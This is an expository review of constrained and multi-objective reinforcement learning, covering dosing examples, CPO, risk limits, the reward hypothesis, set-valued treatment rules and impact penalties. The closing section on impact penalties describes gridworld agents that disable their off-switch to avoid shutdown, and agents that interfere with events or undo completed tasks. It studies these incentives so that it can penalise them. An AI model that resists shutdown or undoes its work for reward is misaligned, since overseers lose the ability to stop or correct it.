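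Liu and colleagues also calculated how much data the method needs. If small violations are acceptable, the required number of samples for a problem with |*S*| states and |*A*| actions grows as

|*S*||*A*| / ((1 − γ)³ε²),

where ε is the permitted error. If the policy must meet the limit exactly, the number grows as

|*S*||*A*| / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²),

where ζ is the margin by which the safest policy beats the limit. Halving the margin quadruples the bound. These results also assume a simulator that can try any action in any state, which no hospital has for its patients.

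Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, writes that Lagrangian and penalty methods often enforce limits weakly or oscillate. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe two remedies for oscillation. One adjusts the Lagrange multiplier with a PID controller, which responds to past violations, the current violation and its rate of change. The other, an augmented Lagrangian, adds a penalty term. They note that both remain very sensitive to their settings.

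Hazra and colleagues' own method, IP3O, fixes the weight η on the cost and changes the shape of the penalty. If *x* is the estimated excess over the limit, the penalty is *x* when *x* is positive and α(*e*^(*x*/α) − 1) when it is negative, where α is now a constant that sets the curve's shape. The policy therefore gets a small bonus for reducing the cost below the limit, but the bonus levels off, so the policy gains little from going far below it. They prove that training can reach the constrained optimum if η is at least as large as the true multiplier, which would be 16 in the dosing example. The designer usually doesn't know the true multiplier in advance.

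### Constrained Policy Optimization

The Lagrangian method promises a feasible policy only at the end of training. Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy along the way to stay close to the limit, which matters if the program learns on real equipment or real people. Their method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy π_k and record the rewards and costs.
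2. Estimate the *advantage* of each action, which is how much more reward it brings than the policy's average in that state. Do the same for the cost.
3. Find the new policy with the largest predicted gain in reward, among those whose predicted cost is within the limit and whose action probabilities are close to the current ones.
4. Check the predictions against the recorded data and shrink the change until they satisfy the limit.
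5. If no nearby policy appears feasible, ignore the reward and take a step that only reduces the cost.

The conditions in step 3 are

*J*_C(π_k) + E[*A*_C] / (1 − γ) ≤ *d* and KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ,

where *A*_C is the cost advantage and KL is an average measure of how much the action probabilities have changed. The second condition defines a *trust region*, a neighbourhood in which predictions made from the old policy's data should still be roughly right. CPO also uses a multiplier, but it calculates a new one at every step instead of carrying the old one forward, which removes the lag.

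In the dosing example, CPO could start with 10% of patients on the high dose, move to 16%, and then stop at 20% because the predicted risk has reached 0.10. It settles on the mixture because it adjusts the probability *q* directly, in small steps.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after each step is at most

*d* + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²,

where ε_C is the new policy's largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, in any state. This guarantee is weak for long problems. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε_C. If a bad step costs 1, no policy can have a total discounted cost above 100, yet an ε_C of only 0.1 already gives a permitted excess of 140. The bound also ignores errors in estimating the advantages, so the case for CPO rests mainly on experiments.

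Those experiments used simulated robots. Some were rewarded for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone, and others were rewarded for collecting apples but had to avoid bombs. CPO kept the cost near its limit in every task. A Lagrangian method with the same kind of trust region usually met the limit by the end of training but exceeded it along the way. In one task it worked well until about iteration 350, when a four-legged robot learned to run and the cost rose faster than the Lagrange multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at a very high value, 1,000, prevented violations for the simplest robot but could greatly reduce its reward.

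Using a fixed penalty weight did worse. For the four-legged robot, a weight of 1 produced policies with huge costs, and a weight of 5 produced policies that never earned any reward. To build in a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues also added to the cost a learned prediction of whether the robot was about to enter an unsafe state. This offset almost all of the method's remaining approximation errors.

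### What kind of limit to set

Every limit so far has applied to an expected value. A policy can keep the average over patients within the limit while some patients exceed it. The table below lists several stricter options. In it, *C* is one patient's total cost, such as hours of low glucose in a month, ℓ is the limit on *C*, and ε is a small share such as 5%. In the last two rows, *c*ₜ is the cost at step *t* and *b* is the limit at each step.

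| Limit on | Condition | What can still happen to one patient |
|---|---|---|
| The average | E[*C*] ≤ ℓ | Any amount of harm, if others have little |
| The probability of exceeding ℓ | P(*C* > ℓ) ≤ ε | Any amount of harm, if this happens to few enough patients |
| The tail | Average of the worst ε share ≤ ℓ | Harm above ℓ, if the rest of the worst group has less |
| The peak | Largest *c*ₜ ≤ *b* on every possible path | Many moderate harms that add up |
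| Every stage | P(*c*ₜ > *b*) ≤ δₜ at each *t* | A rare harm at any stage, with more chances in longer treatment |

Three invented policies, each tried on 100 patients, show how the first three limits differ. The threshold is 10 hours of low glucose a month, and ε is 5%.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patients | 90 with 2 hours | 96 with 2 hours | 95 with 2 hours |
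| The others | 10 with 40 hours | 4 with 40 hours | 5 with 9 hours |
| Average | 5.8 hours | 3.5 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Share above 10 hours | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Average of the worst 5% | 40 hours | 32.4 hours | 9 hours |

All three policies satisfy a limit on the average. Policy B also satisfies a limit on the probability, but Policy A doesn't. Policy B would still satisfy that limit if the hours of its four worst patients doubled to 80, because the probability doesn't depend on how far a patient goes over. Only Policy C satisfies a limit on the tail.

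A limit on an average needs a stated period. Agnihotri developed one CPO-style method for long-run averages and another for totals within a fixed episode. A long-run average suits lifelong insulin treatment, where the harm per month matters indefinitely, while a per-episode total suits a hospital stay.

**Probability and tail limits** are known in finance as limits on Value-at-Risk and Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR), respectively. A designer can express a probability limit as an ordinary CMDP by using a cost of 1 for each patient who exceeds ℓ and 0 for everyone else. But a strict limit leaves few nonzero costs to learn from. If 2% of patients exceed ℓ, the cost is 0 for the other 98%.

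Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid the problem by using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every patient's total cost. Cantelli's inequality says that, whatever the shape of the distribution, the probability of exceeding the mean by at least *k* is at most σ² / (σ² + *k*²). To guarantee a probability of at most ε, it is enough that

μ + σ√(1/ε − 1) ≤ ℓ.

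For ε = 2%, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. If the outcome were normally distributed, about two would be enough. The rule is stricter than the CVaR limit, which is stricter than the probability limit.

Tangri and Calliess tested their method, Canary, on three simulated tasks with a 2% limit and 30 training runs per method. They compared it with CPO using the 0-or-1 cost, with CVaR-CPO, which limits the tail, and with PPO, a standard method with no limit. Each cell gives the average share of episodes over the threshold in the second half of training, then the reward.

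| Task | Canary | CVaR-CPO | CPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run on a limited battery | 0.2%, 81 | 3.8%, 123 | 3.0%, 203 | 69.4%, 1,321 |
| Reach a goal past hazards | 1.1%, 4.0 | 1.5%, 6.4 | 6.0%, 12.1 | 51.2%, 69.0 |
| Cross an icy lake | 1.6%, 0.67 | 2.0%, 0.93 | 4.1%, 0.96 | 30.8%, 1.0 |

Canary was the only method whose average met the limit by a comfortable margin in every task, but it gave up a lot of reward. On the icy lake it met the limit in 87% of runs, against 53% for CVaR-CPO, and earned about 30% less reward. In the hazard task both methods met the limit in 87% of runs. In the first two tasks every Canary run ended up violating the stricter Cantelli rule, so its margin came from how conservative the inequality is, not from satisfying the rule.

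The battery task also shows why designers shouldn't assume a normal distribution. Given Canary's mean and standard deviation on that task, a normal curve predicts a violation about once in a billion episodes, but the actual rate was about one in 500.

**Peak limits.** A count of low hours can also hide one severe low, since an hour at 2.0 mmol/L counts the same as an hour at 3.7. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) studies limits on the largest cost along a path. It shows that strong duality can fail for such limits, so the Lagrangian method may miss the best policy.

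Their example has one state and two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 4 at a cost of 0 and ends the process. The risky action gives a reward of 8 at a cost of 0.5 and returns to the same state. The discount is 0.9, and the expected peak cost must be at most 0.4. If the policy picks the safe action with probability *p* each time, its expected peak cost is (1 − *p*)/2, so *p* must be at least 0.2, and the best reward is 25.7. The Lagrangian value is 64.8, at a multiplier of 152. For any fixed multiplier, either always taking the risky action or always taking the safe one beats *p* = 0.2, so maximizing the Lagrangian never gives the right policy.

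The gap depends on which policies the designer allows. Suppose a lottery at the start assigned 80% of patients to the risky action forever and 20% to the safe one. The expected peak would be 0.4 and the reward exactly 64.8, but those 80% would reach a peak of 0.5, above the limit of 0.4. Limiting the *expected* peak therefore limits only an average across patients. If no patient's peak may exceed 0.4, only the safe action is acceptable and the reward is 4.

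Mukhopadhyay and colleagues replace the Lagrange multiplier with a rule that trains the policy to reduce cost when its estimated peak cost is too high, and mostly to increase reward otherwise. They also vary gravity during training so that the policy has to cope with conditions unlike those in the simulator. On a pole-balancing task with larger changes in gravity than in training, their policy had a peak cost of zero, while the Lagrangian policy exceeded the limit. On a simulated running robot, their policy also stayed within its limit and earned the most reward in altered gravity. The Lagrangian policy in the robot test was trained to limit total cost rather than peak cost, so the difference partly reflects the kind of limit.

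Limits can apply at every stage of a process. Engineers who run chemical plants often set a probability limit for each time step, such as keeping the temperature below a critical value with 99% probability. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* that limits on expected values are typically insufficient for most engineering systems. In medicine, a limit at each stage prevents a policy from offsetting severe toxicity in the first cycle of chemotherapy with mild toxicity later. Statisticians have estimated treatment rules with such limits from trial data.

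Small risks at each stage still add up. With a 1% risk on each of 30 days, a patient has a 26% chance of at least one event if the days are independent, and up to 30% if they are not. To keep the monthly risk below 1% without assuming independence, the designer would have to limit the daily risk to about 0.03%. Directly testing that the daily risk is no higher than this, at the usual 95% confidence level, would take about 9,000 patient-days without an event.

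## Theory: whether a single reward can replace separate outcomes

If a designer knew the right Lagrange multiplier in advance, adding the outcome to the reward, weighted by that multiplier, would be simpler than keeping a separate limit. Researchers disagree about whether a suitable single weight always exists.

### The case for one number

Richard Sutton, one of the researchers behind Horde, proposed the *reward hypothesis* in 2004. It holds that all goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the learner receives. In "Reward is enough" (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further and argued that maximising reward could account for intelligence. Silver and his colleagues accepted that people have several objectives at once, but wrote that a single reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives" (quoted in Vamplew,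 Smith and colleagues, "Scalar reward is not enough", 2021). They saw methods for multiple objectives as answers to special cases and preferred one general method covering them all.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly when the hypothesis is true. It starts from the designer's preferences between possible histories, and between lotteries over histories, and lists five axioms for these preferences.

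| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | A patient cannot compare losing some sight with losing some years of life |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | A clinician prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C |
| Independence | If A is better than B, a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, with the rest of the lottery unchanged | A limit on the average risk |
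| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B | A harm so bad that no chance of it is acceptable |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step | A third severe episode matters far more than a second |

The first four are the classical axioms of expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s. They guarantee that a reward exists, but it may depend on the patient's entire history. With the fifth axiom, the reward can depend on the latest step alone, which makes it a *Markov reward*. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

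The reward hypothesis therefore holds for only some goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts it for every goal must deny that values can be incomparable or incommensurable.

### The axioms and the dosing example

In the dosing example, the standard dose has a benefit of 6 and a risk of 0.05, and the high dose has a benefit of 10 and a risk of 0.30. The 0.10 limit on risk led to giving the high dose to a random 20% of patients. Suppose the designer replaces the limit with a weight on risk.

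| Weight | Standard dose for all | High dose for 20% | High dose for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| 16 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

As with the Lagrange multiplier, the choice switches from the high dose to the standard dose at a weight of 16. At exactly 16, every mixture of the two doses scores the same, including the high dose for everyone, which has three times the permitted risk. No weight makes the 20% policy the only best choice. A more elaborate reward would not help, because the 20% policy would still score four-fifths of one dose's score plus one-fifth of the other's, which can never be higher than both.

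Bowling and colleagues show that constrained problems can break the independence and continuity axioms, and this one breaks both. Giving everyone the standard dose is better than giving everyone the high dose, because the high dose would exceed the risk limit. But if 80% of patients get the standard dose, the high dose is better for the other 20%, since it raises the benefit and brings the average risk only up to the limit of 0.10. The preference between the two doses reverses because of what other patients receive, which independence forbids.

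The ranking of policies under the limit violates continuity. The 20% policy is best, the standard dose for all is second, and the high dose for all is worst. Continuity requires some lottery between the best and the worst to be exactly as good as the second. But any chance of the worst policy, however small, pushes the average risk above 0.10, so every such lottery is worse than the standard dose for all.

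A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that the limit is at fault. Independence would rule out the unfairness described earlier, where frail patients' doses depended on other people's health. Also, nobody who counts each side effect as a fixed loss of benefit would like the 20% policy best. They should want the high dose for everyone if a side effect is as bad as losing 10 points of benefit, and for nobody if it is as bad as losing 20.

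This reply seems right when each patient's harm matters only to that patient, but it fails when the total harm matters in itself. For example, if a ward can treat only 100 side effects among every 1,000 patients, the 101st does more damage than the earlier ones, so whether one more patient can safely have the high dose depends on the other patients.

### Goals that a reward cannot express

A designer who would never assign doses by lottery might not mind that no weight selects a lottery. But Vamplew and colleagues object that, even without lotteries, some good compromises are not the best choice under any set of weights.

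If the example also includes a medium dose, with a benefit of 6.5 and a risk of 0.10, and everyone must get the same dose, the medium dose becomes the best choice under the limit of 0.10. For a weighted reward to select it, the weight must be below 10 for it to beat the standard dose and above 17.5 for it to beat the high dose. No weight meets both conditions, so a designer could try every weight and never find out that the medium dose was a reasonable option.

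A suitable reward always exists if the designer already knows which single action is right in every state. The reward can then be +1 for that action and −1 for any other, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes. But that designer would not need to train a policy.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered looser goals, such as a set of acceptable policies. They asked whether a reward can make every policy in the set optimal and every other policy worse. For some sets no reward can do this, and one of their examples is the set of policies in which an agent on a grid always moves in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

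A medical example is a rule that a patient may have drug X or drug Y but should get the same one at both visits. If the state records only which visit it is, no reward can make both consistent courses (XX and YY) score higher than both inconsistent ones (XY and YX). The totals for XX and YY add up to the same sum as the totals for XY and YX, because each sum contains the same four rewards, one for each drug at each visit.

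Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that there is none:

1. Calculate how often each acceptable policy visits each state, with discounting.
2. Do the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action.
3. Use a linear program to look for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same value and all the others a lower one.

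They ran it on random sets of policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also proved that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A reward that correctly expresses a hospital's goal may therefore fail to express the same goal elsewhere.

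Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a stricter test, requiring the reward to rank all policies in the designer's order. Training on a realistic problem seldom finds the best policy, so the reward has to guide the choice among the rest. They prove that a reward can reproduce an order based on several outcomes only if that order is the same as ranking policies by a fixed weighted sum of the outcomes. Maximizing one outcome subject to a limit on another fails the test unless every policy meets the limit, no policy can go beyond it, or both outcomes rank policies identically.

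The dosing example shows why. The designer prefers to have more patients on the high dose until their share reaches 20%, and fewer beyond that. The expected value of any reward changes linearly with this share, so it can only rise throughout, fall throughout or stay flat.

Skalse and Abate obtain similar results for two other kinds of goal. One is caution about risk, such as preferring a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. The other concerns what remains possible, such as a requirement that treatment never rule out a later operation. A designer who knows the environment in full can list the states from which the operation is impossible and penalise them, but must redo the list for each new environment.

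Some of these failures disappear if the state includes more information. If it includes the first drug, a reward can favour using the same drug at the second visit. The running count of severe episodes described earlier works in the same way, and Bowling and colleagues note that the same remedy works for caution about risk. A limit on an average across patients is harder to handle this way, because the state would have to include what other patients had received. If a patient cannot compare two outcomes at all, there is no information the designer could add to the state to solve the problem.

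### Keeping the outcomes separate

The main alternative, *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, keeps a list of rewards, one for each outcome. Vamplew and colleagues reverse Silver and colleagues' argument about generality. They argue that a method that handles lists of any length is more general, because a single reward is a list with one entry. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can characterise any chosen set of policies that take one fixed action in each state, whereas a single reward can characterise only some such sets.

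A list of outcomes can rule out some policies, even though it doesn't determine which is best. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy does better on one outcome without doing worse on another. If policies A and B from the first insulin example are the only choices, both are Pareto-optimal, since A has fewer lows and B has more time in range. A third policy with 79% of time in range and 5% below it would not be Pareto-optimal, because A does better on both outcomes.

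Someone still has to choose among the Pareto-optimal policies, but the choice can wait until after training. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) separates the reward, which records what happened, from a *utility function*, which describes how much the user values it. A program can learn policies for many utility functions at once, for example with one neural network that takes the utility function's weights as an extra input. The user can then see what each policy would do, pick one, and switch later without retraining. Vamplew and colleagues argue that engineers should not make this choice.

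The designer also has to decide whether to apply the utility function to averages or to each patient's outcomes. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives a two-step example with two outcomes. The first step adds 4 points to one outcome at random. At the second step, the program chooses which outcome gets another 4 points. Utility is the lower of the two totals.

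A program that remembers the first step can always balance the two outcomes and get a utility of 4. A program that picks by coin toss averages 4 on each outcome, so it looks just as good if the designer applies the utility to the averages. But half the time it gives one outcome 8 points and the other none, so its average utility per case is only 2.

To balance the outcomes, the program must know what has happened so far. Vamplew and Foale point out that it therefore needs the reward signals after deployment, even if it has stopped learning. A dosing policy that becomes more cautious after each episode of low blood sugar would stop working properly if the hospital removed the glucose sensors used in training. Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to estimate the missing signals, then training the policy on those estimates too. In their example, a policy trained on the true signals could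 fall to an average utility of 2 when it had only estimates, while a different first choice guaranteed 3.

Another option is to rank the outcomes in strict order, so that the second matters only when policies tie on the first. In the dosing example, putting risk first gives everyone the standard dose, even if the high dose doubled the benefit and caused only one extra side effect per million patients. Such an order violates the continuity axiom, and Skalse and Abate prove that no single Markov reward can reproduce it except in trivial cases.

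Designers therefore usually want a tolerance. They can find the lowest achievable risk, 0.05, allow 0.05 more, and maximise benefit within that range, which again gives the 20% policy. Measuring the tolerance from the lowest achievable risk avoids the cycles that can arise when a rule compares doses in pairs and ignores differences in risk below 0.05. Suppose three doses have risks of 0.05, 0.09 and 0.13 and benefits of 6, 7 and 8. Under the pairwise rule, the second dose beats the first and the third beats the second, but the first beats the third because its risk is 0.08 lower. These preferences aren't transitive, so the rule doesn't identify a best dose.

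### Recommending a set of treatments

A program can also recommend several treatments instead of settling the trade-off. Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2018), in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*, do this for two outcomes at a time. Clinicians specify how large a difference on each outcome is meaningful, but not how much of one outcome is worth how much of the other. The rule drops a treatment only if the alternative is meaningfully better on one outcome and not meaningfully worse on the other. If neither treatment can be dropped, the rule recommends both.

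In the dosing example, with thresholds of 1 point of benefit and 0.05 of risk, the rule would keep both doses. The clinician and patient would then choose between them, without anyone having to specify the number 16.

Laber and colleagues tried the rule on two sets of trial data. The first came from a depression trial that compared the drug nefazodone alone with the drug plus cognitive behavioural therapy. They used data from the 336 patients in those groups with complete measurements, with depression and physical functioning as the outcomes. With thresholds chosen mainly for illustration, the rule recommended either the combination or both options for almost every patient. The combination had also done best in the trial's original analysis.

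The second set came from CATIE, a trial of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia in which patients could switch drugs. The outcomes were symptoms and body mass index, since several of these drugs cause weight gain. The threshold was 5 percentile points on each outcome.

- **After stopping a drug because of side effects (295 patients).** For a typical patient, olanzapine was about 6.5 points better than the other drugs on symptoms and 8 points worse on body mass index. The rule recommended both options for everyone.
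- **After stopping a drug because it did not work (56 patients).** Clozapine was about 19 points better on symptoms and, for a typical patient, 2 points worse on body mass index. The rule recommended clozapine alone for most patients. For roughly the leanest quarter it recommended both options, because their predicted weight gain exceeded the threshold.
- **First treatment (974 patients).** The best first drug depends on what the clinician will choose later, so the program checked 61,659 possible rules for the second choice. It kept any first drug that at least one of those rules supported.

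The rule ignores the uncertainty in its estimates. The standard error for olanzapine's effect on symptoms gives a 95% interval from about 0 to 13 points, so the real difference could easily be below the threshold. The evidence that lean patients gain more weight on clozapine is even weaker, and the apparent difference could well be due to chance.

Laber and colleagues also used simulated patients to compare the set-valued rule with a fixed weighted sum. The two outcomes favored different treatments for 10%, 45% or 80% of patients, depending on the simulation. At 10%, the weighted sum did well unless its weights were badly wrong for the patient. At the higher percentages, slightly wrong weights could be almost as harmful as a clinician who always picked the worse of the recommended treatments. The set-valued rule did consistently better, assuming that clinicians pick the best recommended treatment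 for the patient 75% of the time, which the simulation didn't test.

Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, build sets from a single reward. They keep every action that is nearly as good as the best one and let the clinician choose among them on other grounds, such as side effects. If *V*\*(*s*) is the best achievable value in state *s*, a set-valued policy must satisfy

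*V*(*s*) ≥ (1 − ζ) *V*\*(*s*) in every state,

where ζ is the permitted loss and *V* assumes that the clinician picks the worst action in the set every time.

The worst-case assumption matters because small losses add up. If every action in the set is within 5% of the best, assuming perfect treatment afterwards, ten such choices in a row could lose 40% of the value. Tang and colleagues therefore change the standard learning update so that it estimates future value from the worst action still in the set. They prove that this works when rewards are never negative and no state can recur.

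They applied the method to the records of 20,940 patients with sepsis, with 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses and the usual reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death. The proof doesn't cover this reward, because it can be negative. With a permitted loss of 5%, half the states had more than one recommended action, and healthier patients had more options than sicker ones. By one off-policy estimate, choosing at random among the recommended actions had a value of 84.3, compared with 91.6 for the single best policy, a loss of about 8%. By another, the values were 89.7 and 92.2, a loss of about 3%.

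In some states, the method rated very high doses of both treatments as nearly equivalent to giving neither. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that treatment made little difference. Hidden differences between the patients who received each treatment could produce the same pattern, so a clinician shouldn't treat the two options as interchangeable on this evidence.

Laber and colleagues' rule accounts for side effects and leaves the clinician to decide cases in which they conflict with benefit. Tang and colleagues' sets reflect survival alone, so two actions in a set may differ greatly in harm without any warning to the clinician. A system that uses such sets should show the predicted side effects next to each option, which would make side effects a reported outcome.

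### Who chooses the weights and limits

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, accepts that composite rewards make training possible but argues that their weights contain judgements about timing, severity and trade-offs. Zhao wants researchers to vary the weights as a primary analysis. If a small change in the weights produces a very different policy, the researchers have found a problem with their specification and have no basis for declaring a winner.

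Zhao also argues that absolute clinical exclusions should not be encoded only as large negative rewards, because training can trade them off against other rewards. If a forbidden event carries a penalty of 1,000 points, an action that gains 2 points and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing the event still has a positive expected reward, since the expected penalty is only 1 point. If the event never occurs in the training data, its estimated risk may be zero, and then no penalty, however large, will discourage the action. Very large penalties can also stop a program from learning anything useful, as happened with Achiam and colleagues' four-legged robot at a penalty weight of 5.

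The designer can avoid these problems by removing the action, for example by making a program unable to select penicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, whatever the reward. This works for actions that the designer can identify in advance, but it can't rule out every harmful result. Every effective insulin dose carries some risk of hypoglycaemia, so a rule that excluded any chance of it would exclude insulin. For such harms the designer still needs a weight or a limit.

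Setting a limit also takes judgement, because somebody has to choose the number, the period it covers and the patients it averages over. A limit can also be stricter than the people who set it want. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew and colleagues describe a mining company that could treat its delivery contracts as unbreakable, although its managers might accept a breach if the potential gain were large enough. With the other alternatives, somebody must instead choose the tolerance in an ordered ranking, the meaningful difference in Laber and colleagues' rule, or the permitted loss in Tang and colleagues' sets.

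Limits are therefore not neutral, but clinicians can set them more easily than weights. The American Diabetes Association sets a 4% ceiling on low glucose, for example, whereas few doctors could say how many hours of mildly high glucose are as bad as one low hour. The advantage is only partial, because the ceiling still implies a weight that nobody has stated. In the dosing example, the limit implied a weight of 16 points per side effect. Conversely, a weight of 20 implies a side-effect rate of 5%. A designer who publishes both the side-effect rate and the weight lets clinicians object to either. Zhao asks research teams to record who chose the objective, whose outcomes count and which rules must never be broken, and teams that use limits have as much reason to do so as teams that use weights.

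## Experiments in simple simulated worlds: side effects the designer did not list

Predictions, limits and weights cover only outcomes that somebody has named. In ACCORD, the expected harm explained few of the extra deaths. Designers of learning programs usually add a penalty each time they notice a new side effect. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that these penalties don't address effects the designer has neither foreseen nor observed.

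An *impact penalty* is an attempt to cover the rest without a list. It lowers the reward when the agent, meaning the program that acts, changes the world more than the task requires. The penalised reward has the form

*r*(*s*, *a*) − λ × (distance from a baseline).

The baseline is the situation used for comparison, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and λ sets how heavily impact is penalized. Most tests use gridworlds, small maps of squares on which an agent moves up, down, left or right. A common example is a robot that earns a reward for crossing a room quickly and has a vase in its path.

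### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by what the agent could still achieve afterwards. A broken vase rules out every later task that involves the vase, possibly including one the designer will want. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), starts from a set of auxiliary reward functions *R*₁, …, *R*ₙ, which can be as arbitrary as random numbers attached to states. For each one, the agent learns *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*), the largest discounted sum of *R*ᵢ it could obtain after taking action *a* in state *s*. Horde's control demons learned policies for the same kind of goal. The penalty adds up how far an action changes these values, compared with doing nothing (∅):

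*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅).

Dividing by the total attainable value stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

The numbers below are invented and treat each route across the room as a single action.

| Attainable value of | Do nothing | Through the vase | Around the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting flowers in the vase | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |
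| Reaching the window | 8 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Fetching a book | 7 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Total change | 0 | 11 | 1.5 |
| Total change divided by 25 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.06 |

Suppose the short route earns a reward of 1 and the long route 0.9. With λ = 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, the short route scores 1 − 0.67 × 0.44 = 0.71 and the long one 0.9 − 0.67 × 0.06 = 0.86, so the agent walks around the vase. With λ below about 0.26, it would take the short route and break the vase, and with λ above 15 it would not cross the room.

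Getting closer to the window counts against the agent as much as getting further from the book. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses because an agent that people are about to switch off can raise almost every attainable value by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

Even with gains included, comparing single actions can miss a delayed effect. Suppose the agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, only 1 less, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. Simulating several further steps of doing nothing after each option reveals the effect. The agent is then still running in one simulation and shut down in the other, and the difference is about 250.

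### What to compare the agent's action with

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines in small test worlds and showed that the choice of baseline can itself cause bad behaviour.

The simplest baseline for measuring impact is the state of the world at the start. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a diner, and the agent can reach its goal equally fast with or without touching the dish. Once the diner eats the sushi, the world differs from its starting state, and some future possibilities are gone. With this baseline, an agent using AUP's measure of impact took the sushi off the belt. Researchers call it *interference* when an agent prevents an event that would have happened anyway and has nothing to do with its task.

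An *inaction* baseline removes that incentive by comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted, but it creates another problem. A second belt carries a vase towards a fall, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. The vase breaks in the comparison world, so the agent keeps being penalized while the real vase is intact. Under five of the eight penalties tested with this baseline, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*. A medical program with the same flaw would have a reason to undo a cure after being rewarded for it.

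The third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. A penalty measured against it counts each action once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing a completed task. Every penalty that used this baseline passed both belt tests when simulated future steps were added to catch delayed effects.

Turner and colleagues (2019) ran a similar comparison on five tests. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet that was already moving.

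| Method | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| AUP with simulated future steps | None |
| AUP without simulated future steps | Off-switch |
| AUP penalising losses only | Off-switch |
| AUP with inaction baseline | Vase |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | Off-switch, pallet |
| Relative reachability | Off-switch, vase |
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |

Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to protect the crate, which suggests that an agent's ability to achieve one goal is correlated with its ability to achieve many others. But the version that passed every test had a perfect model of its world.

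### Relative reachability and future tasks

Relative reachability, the method of Krakovna and colleagues (2018), counts states instead of goals. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is *R*(*x*; *y*) = E[γᴺ], where *N* is the number of steps the best route takes. If *s*′ is the baseline state and *S* is the set of all states, the penalty for being in *s* is

(1/|*S*|) Σ_y max(*R*(*s*′; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0).

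With γ = 0.9, a state that was two steps away and is now four adds 0.81 − 0.66 = 0.15 to the sum. If it is now out of reach, it adds 0.81. A state that is now closer adds nothing.

An older approach checks only whether the agent can return to where it started. It gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so once a task requires any irreversible step, further damage adds no penalty. In a test with a box in the agent's way, every push was irreversible. Under the older penalty, the agent could shove the box into a corner, while relative reachability and AUP led it to push the box sideways, to a spot where the box could still be moved. Relative reachability requires a lot of computation because it compares all pairs of states. A world with 1,000 states needs a million reachabilities, and Krakovna and colleagues say the exact method is intractable beyond gridworlds.

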